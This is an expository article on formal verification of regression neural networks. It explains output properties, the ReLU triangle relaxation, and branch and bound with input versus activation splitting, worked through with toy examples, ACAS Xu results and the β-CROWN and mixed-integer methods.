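# Input splitting and activation splitting in the verification of regression neural networks, and what verifiers support

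## Verification questions for networks with continuous outputs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network's outputs stay acceptable for every input in some region. Testing can't prove this, because each test covers one input and a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many. A network can pass millions of tests and still produce a bad output for an untested input. This risk matters most where a network advises pilots, steers a vehicle or regulates equipment.

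According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), researchers most often study the local robustness of classifiers, which means that small changes to an input should not change its label. A classifier picks one label from a list, whereas a regression network has outputs that people read as numbers, such as an angle, a voltage or a control signal. Engineers ask different questions about regression networks, though most of these questions rely on the same piece of mathematics.

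### The problem and its three answers

A verification problem consists of a network $f$ with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, a region $C$ of inputs, and a condition $P$ on the outputs. The task, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, state it, is to prove

$$x \in C \implies P(f(x)).$$

The input region $C$ is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A common choice is the set of all $x$ that differ from a reference input $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. An input in $C$ that violates the property $P$ is a counterexample.

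A verifier returns one of three answers: proved, violated (with a counterexample), or unknown. The literature often states these answers in terms of satisfiability. The formula given to the solver describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that no input fits the description and the property holds, while "satisfiable" (SAT) means that the solver found a violation. The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, follows this convention. Its 2026 rules, in the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for an unknown or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The large penalty is sensible because a false proof could put a faulty controller into service, whereas an unknown only wastes an engineer's time.

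A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no, given enough time. Usage of "complete" varies; *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses it to mean only that every reported violation is real. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. They compute an outer bound on the output once, and if that bound satisfies the condition, the property is proved. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be much wider than the true range of outputs.

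Both definitions assume exact real arithmetic, which the computers running these tools don't use. VNN-COMP therefore reruns each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output satisfies the counterexample's conditions only within an absolute tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers don't count that result against another tool's proof. A regression property that holds by less than such a margin in exact arithmetic is therefore unreliable in practice.

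### What engineers ask of a regression network

The simplest question is a one-sided limit. For a network with a single output, or for one chosen output of a larger network, the claim is

$$f(x) \le c \quad \text{for all } x \in C,$$

or the same with $\ge$. A predicted temperature must not exceed a ceiling, say.

A tolerance property puts a limit on both sides of a reference value:

$$|f(x) - y_0| \le \tau \quad \text{for all } x \in C.$$

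Here $y_0$ is typically the network's own output at $x_0$, or a measured value. This is the nearest regression counterpart of local robustness. In classification, the threshold is the point at which the label changes, but in regression someone has to choose $\tau$, and a network can be robust at one $\tau$ and not at a slightly smaller one.

Sometimes there is no threshold to check, and what the engineer wants is the output range itself:

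$$\left[\, \min_{x \in C} f(x),\ \max_{x \in C} f(x) \,\right].$$

Finally, a network's outputs may have to satisfy a relation at each input, for instance $f_1(x) \le f_2(x)$ if the two outputs are the lower and upper ends of a forecast interval. The general linear form is $a^\top f(x) \le b$, for a fixed vector $a$ and number $b$.

Relations of this kind compare outputs at the same $x$, whereas global robustness compares outputs at two separate inputs. For regression, it requires that $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as a separate problem because a condition on the output of one run cannot express it.

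Now the classifier's question. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest, so robustness for class $k$ means

$$f_k(x) > f_i(x) \quad \text{for all } i \ne k \text{ and all } x \in C.$$

Formally, a classification property is another relation between outputs, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no label, but it can change the answer for one-sided limits and tolerance properties on the same outputs unless their constants are adjusted.

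### One scalar function and its sign

All of these questions except the output range reduce to proving that $h(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in $C$, where $h(x) = s(f(x))$ and $s$ turns the network's outputs into one number. Shi, Jin and colleagues use this form in *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*.

| Question | Scalar function $h(x)$ |
|---|---|
| One-sided limit $f(x) \le c$ | $c - f(x)$ |
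| Tolerance $\lvert f(x) - y_0\rvert \le \tau$ | $\min\{\, \tau - f(x) + y_0,\ \ \tau + f(x) - y_0 \,\}$ |
| Linear relation $a^\top f(x) \le b$ | $b - a^\top f(x)$ |
| Classifier keeps class $k$ | $\min_{i \ne k}\{\, f_k(x) - f_i(x) \,\}$ |

(The regression rows strictly call for $h(x) \ge 0$. The difference matters only if an output touches its limit exactly.)

To convert a linear inequality, Bunel and colleagues append a layer to the network, with the inequality's coefficients as weights and its constant as the bias, and then check the sign of the new output's minimum. If several inequalities must all hold, $h$ is the smallest of their functions; if at least one must hold, $h$ is the largest. Max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, can express both. A tool can also handle the inequalities one by one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*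 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, describes this approach for conditions joined by "and".

A tolerance property on one output amounts to two linear inequalities over the input region, while robustness of a ten-class classifier amounts to nine. Since both properties are sets of linear inequalities, their form can't explain why verifiers would support regression networks less well, if they do.

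*Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification remains NP-hard even for a network with a single input and a single output, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof relies on an input interval whose length can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write its endpoints. This worst-case result therefore reveals little about how hard it is to verify a network on a small box around a measured input.

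### Finding an output range with yes-or-no queries

The range question differs from the others because its answer is a pair of numbers, while a verifier of the kind above returns a verdict. Methods that need little computation do give an interval that is sure to contain the output, but it can be too wide to use. Strong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most extreme steering angle lies "somewhere between -40 and 80 degrees", from which nobody can deduce much about the car.

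Repeated halving closes the gap. Suppose a quick bound shows that the output lies between 0 and 10, and the engineer wants its maximum to within 0.01. Ask the verifier whether $f(x) \le 5$ for all $x$ in $C$. If the answer is "proved", the maximum lies between 0 and 5. If it is "violated", the counterexample has an output above 5, so the maximum lies between 5 and 10. The interval of uncertainty is now 5 wide instead of 10, and the next query goes to its midpoint. After $k$ queries the width is $10/2^k$: nine queries leave about 0.0195, and ten leave about 0.0098. The general count is

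$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\text{initial span}}{\text{precision}} \right\rceil,$$

which here is 10. The minimum takes another 10, so each output costs 20 queries and a network with five outputs costs 100. (A lucky counterexample can save a few, since its actual output may lie well above the midpoint.)

Refining the precision from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of queries per side only from 10 to 14, but the queries are not equally hard. The last few thresholds are all close to the true maximum, and a verifier can prove a threshold just above that maximum only if the error in its bounds is smaller than the remaining gap. If one of those queries returns "unknown", the halving stalls, and the engineer has a valid outer range that is wider than planned.

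Strong and colleagues object that each call in this procedure takes a lot of computation, searches the same region again, and discards most of what the previous call established. They built the optimisation into the search of an existing verifier, Marabou, and got better running times than with bisection. Neither their tool nor MIPVerify, which hands the whole network to a mixed-integer optimiser, was consistently better than the other. Branch and bound (bound the problem, divide it where the bound is inconclusive, repeat) is easy to adapt for optimisation. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a version that tracks both a proved limit on the output and the best value actually reached, and stops when the two are close.

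It is worth checking which "range" a tool computes. *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2024) defines the problem as finding an interval together with the inputs at which the output reaches each end. The bound computation in the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues guarantees only an interval that contains all the outputs. That is often enough. If the interval fits inside $[y_0 - \tau, y_0 + \tau]$, the tolerance property holds, and an engineer who knows the limits beforehand doesn't need to compute the exact range.

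### ReLU and the triangle relaxation

A purely linear network would pose no difficulty. A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients show which corner. The difficulty comes from the activation functions between the layers, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Suppose a verifier has computed bounds $l$ and $u$ on the input $z$ of some neuron, valid for every $x$ in $C$. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron outputs $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. In both cases it is linear over the whole region. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and its graph has a kink inside the interval. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible on/off combinations.

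Linear relaxation avoids the combinations by giving up exactness. It replaces the kinked graph with the triangle that has corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$:

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The upper bound is the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph at $l$ and $u$. It is furthest from the true function at the kink, where the function is 0 and the line is at $-ul/(u-l)$. For $l = -4$ and $u = 4$, that is an error of 2. Many verifiers also use a single line as the lower bound, $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They then only have to carry one linear expression backwards through the layers, from the output to the inputs, which according to Li and colleagues takes about as much computation as a gradient.

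A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how the triangle relaxation can give a tighter bound than interval arithmetic. Its two inputs each lie between −2 and 2, its output is $y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$, and the task is to prove $y > -5$. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a range from 0 to 4 and concludes only that $y \ge -8$, because it allows both ReLUs to reach 4 together. They can't, since their inputs are negatives of each other. The triangle relaxation keeps this relationship by bounding the ReLUs above with the lines $(x_1 + x_2 + 4)/2$ and $(-x_1 - x_2 + 4)/2$. These sum to exactly 4, so $y \ge -4$, which proves the property.

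The lines don't always do so well. Take a signal that follows its input but saturates at 0 and 1, which two neurons can represent:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad -1 \le x \le 2.$$

The true range of $f$ is $[0, 1]$. Both neurons are unstable. The upper line of the first is $2(x+1)/3$, which equals $4/3$ at $x = 1$, although the neuron outputs 1 there. The second neuron's triangle allows it to output 0 at the same point, so the relaxed maximum is $4/3$. A similar calculation gives a relaxed minimum of $-1/3$. A verifier that relied on this bound alone could not prove $f(x) \le 1.2$, even though it is true. With a single lower line for the second neuron, the result depends on the line's slope. A slope of $\alpha = 2/3$ again gives $4/3$, while $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ both give 2. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to tuning these slopes.

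In a deep network the errors build up, because the verifier computes $l$ and $u$ for every unstable neuron by running the same relaxation on the earlier layers. Shi and colleagues note that loose bounds in the middle of a network often produce loose bounds at its output, particularly in deeper networks. Smaller intervals reduce the error. Halving both $l$ and $u$ halves the error at the kink, and a neuron whose sign is fixed has no error.

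### ACAS Xu: five scores and a choice

The ACAS Xu networks, which appear throughout this literature, have features of both regression and classification because they estimate numerical scores that are then used to choose an advisory. ACAS Xu is the version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The original design uses a table of scores, with one score per advisory for each of 120 million discrete situations. The table's 600 million numbers take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce it.

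The version that verifiers work on is an array of 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early complete verifier of the same name, describes these networks and uses them as its case study. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all, and five continuous outputs, the scores. The lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas in the original table the highest score does.

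Julian and colleagues trained the network by regression. They found that the usual loss, mean squared error, reproduced the scores accurately but often changed which advisory scored highest, because the best two scores tend to be close. A standard classification loss would have preserved the top advisory but not the scores. The system needs the scores too, because the aircraft's sensors are imperfect and it averages the scores over several possible situations before choosing an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore used a squared error with a heavier penalty for errors that lower the best advisory's score or raise the others. With this loss, the network kept the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% with mean squared error.

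The properties to verify are just as mixed. Of the ten in *Reluplex*, only the first limits the value of an output. It requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1500 if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The other nine concern the order of the scores. One, for example, requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. MathWorks' guide *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* therefore passes one of those nine to a robustness function with a label and a class count of five. It also rescales the outputs to VNN-COMP's units by subtracting about 7.52 and dividing by about 373.95, which preserves the order of the scores but changes the first property's limit from 1500 to roughly 3.99.

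Whether ACAS Xu counts as regression or classification is partly a convention and depends on the property being tested. The label is also a poor predictor of difficulty. In the *Reluplex* experiments, the solver took about 395,000 seconds to prove property 1 on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Properties 6 and 3 both concern the order of the outputs, but property 6 took about 180,000 seconds on a single network, while property 3 took about 28,000 seconds for 42 networks. Property 3 confines the intruder to a 300-foot band of distances almost straight ahead, and the other two properties cover far larger regions. The networks also differ, so these timings can't isolate a cause, but the size of the region is a more plausible cause than the type of question.

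## How input splitting and activation splitting work

A relaxation that is too loose over a whole region is often tight enough over parts of it, and branch and bound uses this fact. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) describes branch and bound as the dominant technology for building complete verifiers.

### The procedure

Take a property in the form $h(x) > 0$ for all $x$ in $C$, and suppose that the first bound on $h$ has failed to prove it. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at this point contains only the original problem, and repeats the following steps:

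1. Take a subproblem off the list and split it into two that together cover it.
2. Compute a lower bound on $h$ for each of the two.
3. Discard any subproblem whose bound is positive, because it can't contain a counterexample.
4. Run the network on some inputs from the others. If one of them has $h(x) \le 0$, stop and report a violation.
5. Put whatever remains back on the list.

An empty list means that the property holds. If the time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". (Whether the list is certain to empty eventually depends on the kind of split.)

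Bunel and colleagues treat this yes-or-no test as a special case of minimising $h$. The main change is that the record of the lowest value found so far starts at 0 instead of infinity.

The order in which the verifier processes subproblems matters mainly when a counterexample exists, since a proof has to close every subproblem anyway. Bunel and colleagues start with the subproblem that has the lowest bound. α,β-CROWN processes subproblems in large batches, and according to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) changes only the order of subproblems, not the splitting rule.

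An example from Ugare and colleagues shows how a run typically proceeds. The network has four ReLUs and two inputs between 0 and 1, and the verifier must prove that the output plus 14 is never negative. Its first lower bound on this sum is −7. The relaxation allows the point that attains this bound, but the network can't produce it, so it isn't a counterexample and the verifier splits a ReLU. After four splits, all five remaining subproblems have nonnegative lower bounds, which completes the proof after nine bound computations. Splitting all four ReLUs in every combination would have produced 16 subproblems.

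### One claim, proved both ways

Let two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network add them and saturate the sum at 0 and 1:

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1).$$

The output never exceeds 1. The claim to prove is the weaker one that $f \le 1.2$.

Over the whole square, $s$ runs from −2 to 2 and both neurons are unstable. The triangle relaxation lets the first neuron output as much as $(s+2)/2$ and the second as little as $\max(0, s-1)$. The difference between these is at most 1.5, reached at $s = 1$, and this bound is too loose to prove the claim, even though the claim is true.

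Input splitting replaces the box with two smaller boxes, usually by halving one side. Suppose we halve the $x_1$ side. In the half where $x_1 \le 0$, the sum $s$ can't exceed 1, so the second neuron is off. The first neuron's upper line becomes $(s+2)/3$, which is at most 1. In the other half, $s$ runs from −1 to 2, both neurons are still unstable, and the bound is $4/3$. Halving the $x_2$ side of that box finishes the proof.

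Activation splitting divides the problem by the sign of one neuron's input. Lu and Kumar (2019) point out in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* that the chosen neuron then needs no relaxation, because the ReLU is linear on each side of its kink. Splitting the first neuron, whose kink is at $s = 0$, gives two cases. If $s \le 0$, both neurons are off and $f = 0$. If $s \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs exactly $s$, so $f = s - \max(0, s-1)$, which is never more than 1.

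| Subproblem | Range of $s$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Upper bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −2 to 2 | unstable | unstable | 1.5 |
| *Input splitting* | | | | |
| $x_1 \le 0$ | −2 to 1 | unstable | off | 1 |
| $x_1 \ge 0$ | −1 to 2 | unstable | unstable | 1.33 |
| $x_1 \ge 0,\ x_2 \le 0$ | −1 to 1 | unstable | off | 1 |
| $x_1 \ge 0,\ x_2 \ge 0$ | 0 to 2 | on | unstable | 1 |
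| *Activation splitting* | | | | |
| $s \le 0$ | −2 to 0 | off | off | 0 |
| $s \ge 0$ | 0 to 2 | on | unstable | 1 |

Counting the bound computation for the whole square, input splitting takes five computations and ends with three subproblems, while activation splitting takes three and ends with two. Activation splitting needs fewer because the function bends along the diagonal lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and splitting the first neuron cuts the square along the first line. Input splitting can only cut parallel to the sides, so it has to cover a diagonal with boxes.

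With more inputs the gap widens. If $s$ is the sum of $n$ inputs between −1 and 1, it runs from $-n$ to $n$, the first neuron's upper line is $(s+n)/2$, and the bound for the whole box is

$$\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

For 100 inputs that is 50.5, although the true maximum remains 1. A single activation split at $s = 0$ still gives the bounds 0 and 1, because the argument for each side doesn't depend on $n$. Input splitting already needs ten boxes for three inputs if it always halves the longest side, and on six of those the bound is exactly 1.2, which leaves no margin for rounding errors. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration* warns that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which rules out input splitting for images.

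The example favors activation splitting because everything in it depends on one sum, and a neuron happens to have its kink at a useful value of that sum.

### Which input to cut

After an input cut, the verifier can recompute the bounds of every neuron from the smaller box, starting at the first layer. Bunel and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of input splitting. Another is that a smaller box always contains some inputs, whereas activation splitting can produce a combination of neuron states that no input satisfies. With the triangle relaxation, an input cut never enlarges the relaxed output set, because the sets for the two halves together lie inside the original one. How much a cut helps depends a great deal on which input dimension is cut.

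The simplest rule halves the longest side of the input box. It doesn't depend on the network, so it splits the input with the widest range first, even if that input hardly affects the output. Rescaling the inputs can also change which one it splits.

Bunel and colleagues propose trying the cuts out. For each input $i$, their BaBSB rule imagines the two halves, computes a quick lower bound for each, and keeps the worse of the two. It then cuts the input for which this number is highest:

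$$\arg\max_i\ \min\left(\underline{h}_{i,\text{left}},\ \underline{h}_{i,\text{right}}\right).$$

Taking the worse half makes sense because the proof needs both halves. Every decision requires computing two bounds per input, so computation grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

Gradient rules are cheaper. The verifier ReluVal computes an upper limit $U_i$ on how steeply any output can change with input $i$, multiplies it by the side length, and cuts the input with the largest product. α,β-CROWN has a similar rule, which Li and colleagues call "smart branching". Bound propagation ends with a linear lower bound $a^\top x + b$ on $h$, and the rule cuts the input with the largest

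$$|a_i|\,(u_i - l_i),$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of that side. The coefficients $a_i$ are already available at this stage, so the rule takes almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues often prefer it to the longest side, although they say that it doesn't always improve matters.

In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) object that the limit $U_i$ may be far too high, and that even if the network is that steep somewhere, it may be so only in a tiny part of the box. More fundamentally, they argue that the error in the bound comes from the relaxed neurons, so a steep slope does not imply a large error. A purely linear network can be arbitrarily steep and still have an exact bound. The reverse happens in the worked example, where the best linear upper bound over the square is the constant 1.5, so α,β-CROWN's score is zero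 for both inputs even though the relaxation error is considerable.

Their alternative uses shadow prices, a term from economics for the rate at which the best value of an optimisation problem changes when one of its constraints moves. They compute each neuron's limits with a linear program, and the solver supplies the shadow prices along with the answer. Halving a box amounts to moving one of its faces to the middle. From the shadow prices one can estimate the new limits $l'$ and $u'$ of every neuron without solving anything again, and the rule chooses the cut with the smallest total

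$$\sum_{\text{neurons}} \max(0, u')\,\max(0, -l').$$

A neuron with a settled sign adds nothing to the sum. In the worked example, the total for the whole square is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3 = 7$. It drops to 2 in the half with $x_1 \le 0$ and to 4 in the half with $x_1 \ge 0$, which is the half that needed another split.

On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Rubies-Royo and colleagues found that this rule took less time than the gradient rule on eight of the ten properties. The largest saving was on property 3, where the rule cut the time by 64% and the search tree from 464 nodes to 164. On most of the others, it cut the time by between 8% and 23%. On property 8 it needed more nodes than the gradient rule, 245 instead of 95, but that result comes from a single network.

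### Which neuron to split

Splitting an activation removes the relaxation error of one neuron and may tighten the bounds in later layers. A large network can have thousands of unstable neurons, so the verifier has many more splits to choose from than when it splits inputs. Strong branching tries splitting each unstable neuron and measures the improvement. It usually leads to few subproblems, but Lu and Kumar call the computation it requires prohibitive. Reluplex instead repairs inconsistent neurons one at a time and splits only those it has had to repair too often.

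Bunel and colleagues estimate the improvement instead. Their BaBSR score for a neuron with input limits $l < 0 < u$ and bias $b$ is

$$\left|\ \min\left(\frac{u}{u-l}\,\nu b,\ \left(\frac{u}{u-l} - 1\right)\nu b\right) - \frac{ul}{u-l}\max(0, \nu)\ \right|.$$

Here $\nu$ is the neuron's weight in the bound, and it is positive if the bound uses the neuron's upper line. The last term multiplies this weight by the triangle's error at the kink, $-ul/(u-l)$, to give roughly how much the split would improve the bound. The first term estimates how the bias's contribution changes in the less favourable of the two subproblems.

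In the worked example, the first neuron has $l = -2$, $u = 2$, $b = 0$ and $\nu = 1$, so its score is 1. The second has $l = -3$, $u = 1$, $b = -1$ and $\nu = -1$, so its score is 0.75. The rule therefore splits at $s = 0$, the split that proved the claim.

The formula leaves out how a split changes the bound's coefficients in earlier layers so that a single backward pass through the network can score all neurons at once. Bunel and colleagues found that the scores are unreliable when all of them are close to zero, and that splitting neurons in the sparsest convolutional layer often achieves little. If that layer is large, their method avoids splitting its neurons until the scores in the other layers are small.

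Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) is a compromise between this score and strong branching. It shortlists candidates with BaBSR, computes actual bounds for each candidate's two subproblems, and picks the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this as looking one level ahead in the search tree. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a version with a short list is the default in α,β-CROWN. Lu and Kumar trained a second neural network to imitate strong branching, which roughly halved both the number of branches and the time on convolutional image classifiers compared with the best hand-designed rule.

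A toy network in *Learning to Split* (2025) shows why the choice of neuron can matter. Splitting one neuron produces a subproblem that contradicts the conditions for a counterexample, so the verifier closes that branch immediately. Splitting another adds only the constraint $x_1 \le x_2$ on one side and $x_1 \ge x_2$ on the other, and both branches stay open.

### How β-CROWN carries a split into the bound

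An activation split adds a constraint such as $z \ge 0$, where $z$ is the input to the split neuron. Linear programming solvers can include this constraint directly, but they are slow on large networks. Bound propagation is fast, but its last step minimises a linear function over the input box, and the constraint usually can't be written as a bound on a single input. Earlier fast verifiers replaced the split neuron's triangle relaxation with the exact linear function for its side of the split and otherwise ignored the constraint.

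Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring it in with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that turns a constraint into a penalty. For a neuron in the first layer, where $z$ is a linear function of the inputs, the bound is

$$\min_{x \in C,\ z(x) \ge 0} h(x)\ \ge\ \max_{\beta \ge 0}\ \min_{x \in C}\ \left[\,a^\top x + b - \beta z(x)\,\right].$$

Wherever $z \ge 0$, the term $\beta z$ is not negative, so subtracting it can only lower the bound, and the bound stays valid. Wherever $z < 0$, the subtraction raises the expression, which moves the minimum over the box away from inputs outside the subproblem. For the opposite constraint, $z \le 0$, the verifier reverses the sign of the penalty. In deeper layers, it adds the penalty when the backward pass reaches the split neuron, then continues towards the inputs as usual.

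The worked example needs no multiplier if the verifier splits the first neuron, but suppose it splits the second one, at $s = 1$. In the subproblem $s \le 1$ the second neuron is off, and the first has the upper line $(s+2)/2$. Bound propagation over the square still allows $s = 2$ and returns 2, which is worse than the 1.5 it started with. This is an upper bound, so the penalty $\beta(1 - s)$ is added rather than subtracted. With $\beta = 1/2$,

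$$\frac{s+2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - s) = 1.5$$

for every $s$. That is the value a linear program would give with the same neuron limits, and it still doesn't prove the claim. The other subproblem, $s \ge 1$, gives 1.5 as well.

The bound is loose because the proof still uses the first neuron's old limits. If $s \le 1$, the neuron's input is at most 1, which the same multiplier technique can prove when applied to that input. The upper line then becomes $(s+2)/3$, and a multiplier of $1/3$ lowers the bound to 1. The other subproblem's bound also falls to 1. β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, can optimise the neurons' limits in this way together with the final bound, so it can beat a linear program whose limits are fixed in advance.

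Any $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few gradient steps without risking a false proof. The multipliers can also show that a combination of splits is impossible. If one split requires $s \le 0$ and another requires $s \ge 1$, the penalties $\beta(0 - s)$ and $\beta(s - 1)$ add up to $-\beta$, and the upper bound on $f$ falls without limit as $\beta$ grows. No input satisfies both constraints, so the verifier can drop the subproblem.

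Speed is the main practical gain. On one CIFAR-10 network, a classifier of small photographs, the earlier BaBSR verifier with linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches per property. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches, and the share of properties that timed out fell from 36% to 6%. Each branch took less than a thousandth of a second, down from more than two seconds. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, because β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor. Changing only the splitting rule, from BaBSR to FSB, cut the averages to about 208,000 branches and 118 seconds.

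### Leaving the splits to a mixed-integer solver

An engineer can also use activation splitting without writing a splitting rule. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers for such problems have existed for decades. For an unstable neuron with input $z$ and output $a$, the encoding that Bunel and colleagues use adds a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

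$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,\delta, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

If $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $a = 0$. If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth force $a = z$. The description is exact, and the only remaining difficulty is the condition that $\delta$ be a whole number.

The solver begins by dropping that condition and allowing any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $a$ then meet at $\delta = (z - l)/(u - l)$, which gives

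$$a \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This is again the upper line of the triangle relaxation. In the worked example, the relaxed maximum is at $s = 1$, where the first neuron has $\delta = 3/4$. Since $\delta$ must be 0 or 1, the solver creates one subproblem with $\delta = 0$ and another with $\delta = 1$, exactly as in activation splitting. It uses its own general rules to choose which variable to split on and the order of the subproblems.

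The engineer still has to supply $l$ and $u$, and limits that are too wide loosen the bound. If the first neuron's limits were −4 and 4 instead of −2 and 2, the encoding would remain correct, but the first bound would be 2.5 instead of 1.5. MIPplanet, one of the verifiers that Bunel and colleagues tested, therefore takes its limits from a convex relaxation instead of simple interval arithmetic. It also stops the solver as soon as it finds a negative value of $h$, since one counterexample is enough to disprove the property.

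### Few inputs, many neurons

Input splitting has the advantage when a few inputs feed many neurons. For example, the saturating function with a single input $x$ between −1 and 2 has two neurons. Replacing each with 100 copies that have a hundredth of the weight doesn't change the function, and the relaxation still gives $4/3$, but the network now has 200 unstable neurons.

Suppose we split the input range at 0.5. In the left half, all 100 copies of the second neuron are off, and the upper bound on $f$ is 0.5. In the right half, all 100 copies of the first neuron are on, and the upper bound is 1. A single input split therefore fixes the state of 100 neurons in each half and proves that $f \le 1.2$.

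Now split the copies of the first neuron one by one, leaving the limits of the others as they were. Each split removes a hundredth of the relaxation error, so after $j$ splits the bound on the side where $x \ge 0$ is

$$\frac{4}{3} - \frac{j}{300}.$$

It takes 40 splits to reach 1.2, and the proof ends with 41 subproblems instead of two. If the verifier recomputes all the limits after the first split, the constraint $x \ge 0$ fixes the state of every copy, so one activation split is enough. But the verifier then needs linear programs or extra multipliers to apply the constraint to every other neuron, whereas an input split tightens their limits through ordinary bound propagation.

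Real networks don't consist of identical copies, but in a network with few inputs, all the neurons depend on the same few numbers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and halving the range of one of them can change the bounds on all 300 ReLUs.

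## What theory guarantees for each kind of split

Branch and bound proves a property once no open subproblems remain, and the kind of split determines whether the search is certain to reach that point. For ReLU networks, activation splitting always gives a correct yes-or-no answer if the verifier solves the last subproblems exactly. Input splitting guarantees an answer only up to a chosen margin, but this guarantee also covers networks with curved activation functions such as tanh.

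### Activation splitting runs out of neurons

Each activation split fixes the state of one unstable neuron. If the network has $N$ unstable neurons, every neuron has a fixed state after at most $N$ splits along any branch of the search tree. The network is then a linear function of its inputs, and the conditions imposed by the splits are also linear, so minimising $h$ is a linear program. If no input satisfies the conditions, the verifier discards the subproblem. If the minimum is positive, the property holds for that subproblem. Otherwise, the input that attains the minimum is a real counterexample, because the subproblem no longer contains any relaxation.

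Solving that linear program exactly is essential. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, point out that earlier work usually took the completeness of branch and bound for granted, and that with plain bound propagation it fails even after the verifier has split every ReLU. An example is the saturating sum from the previous section, where $s = x_1 + x_2$ with both inputs between −1 and 1, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, and the claim is $f \le 1.2$. In the subproblem $0 \le s \le 1$, $f = s$ and so $f \le 1$. Plain bound propagation ignores the conditions on $s$, maximises $s$ over the whole square and returns 2. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot prove the claim even though it is true. The combination $s \le 0$ and $s \ge 1$ is contradictory, so its subproblem contains no inputs, but plain bound propagation still treats $f$ as $1 - s$ and returns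 a bound of 3.

Xu and colleagues fix this by calling a linear programming solver, but only where they can't avoid it. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN is complete without one. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers β, so gradient ascent converges to the best value. In the example, the penalty $\beta(1-s)$ with $\beta = 1$ turns the bound into exactly 1. (Convergence is a statement about the limit, so a verifier that stops early may not reach the exact value.)

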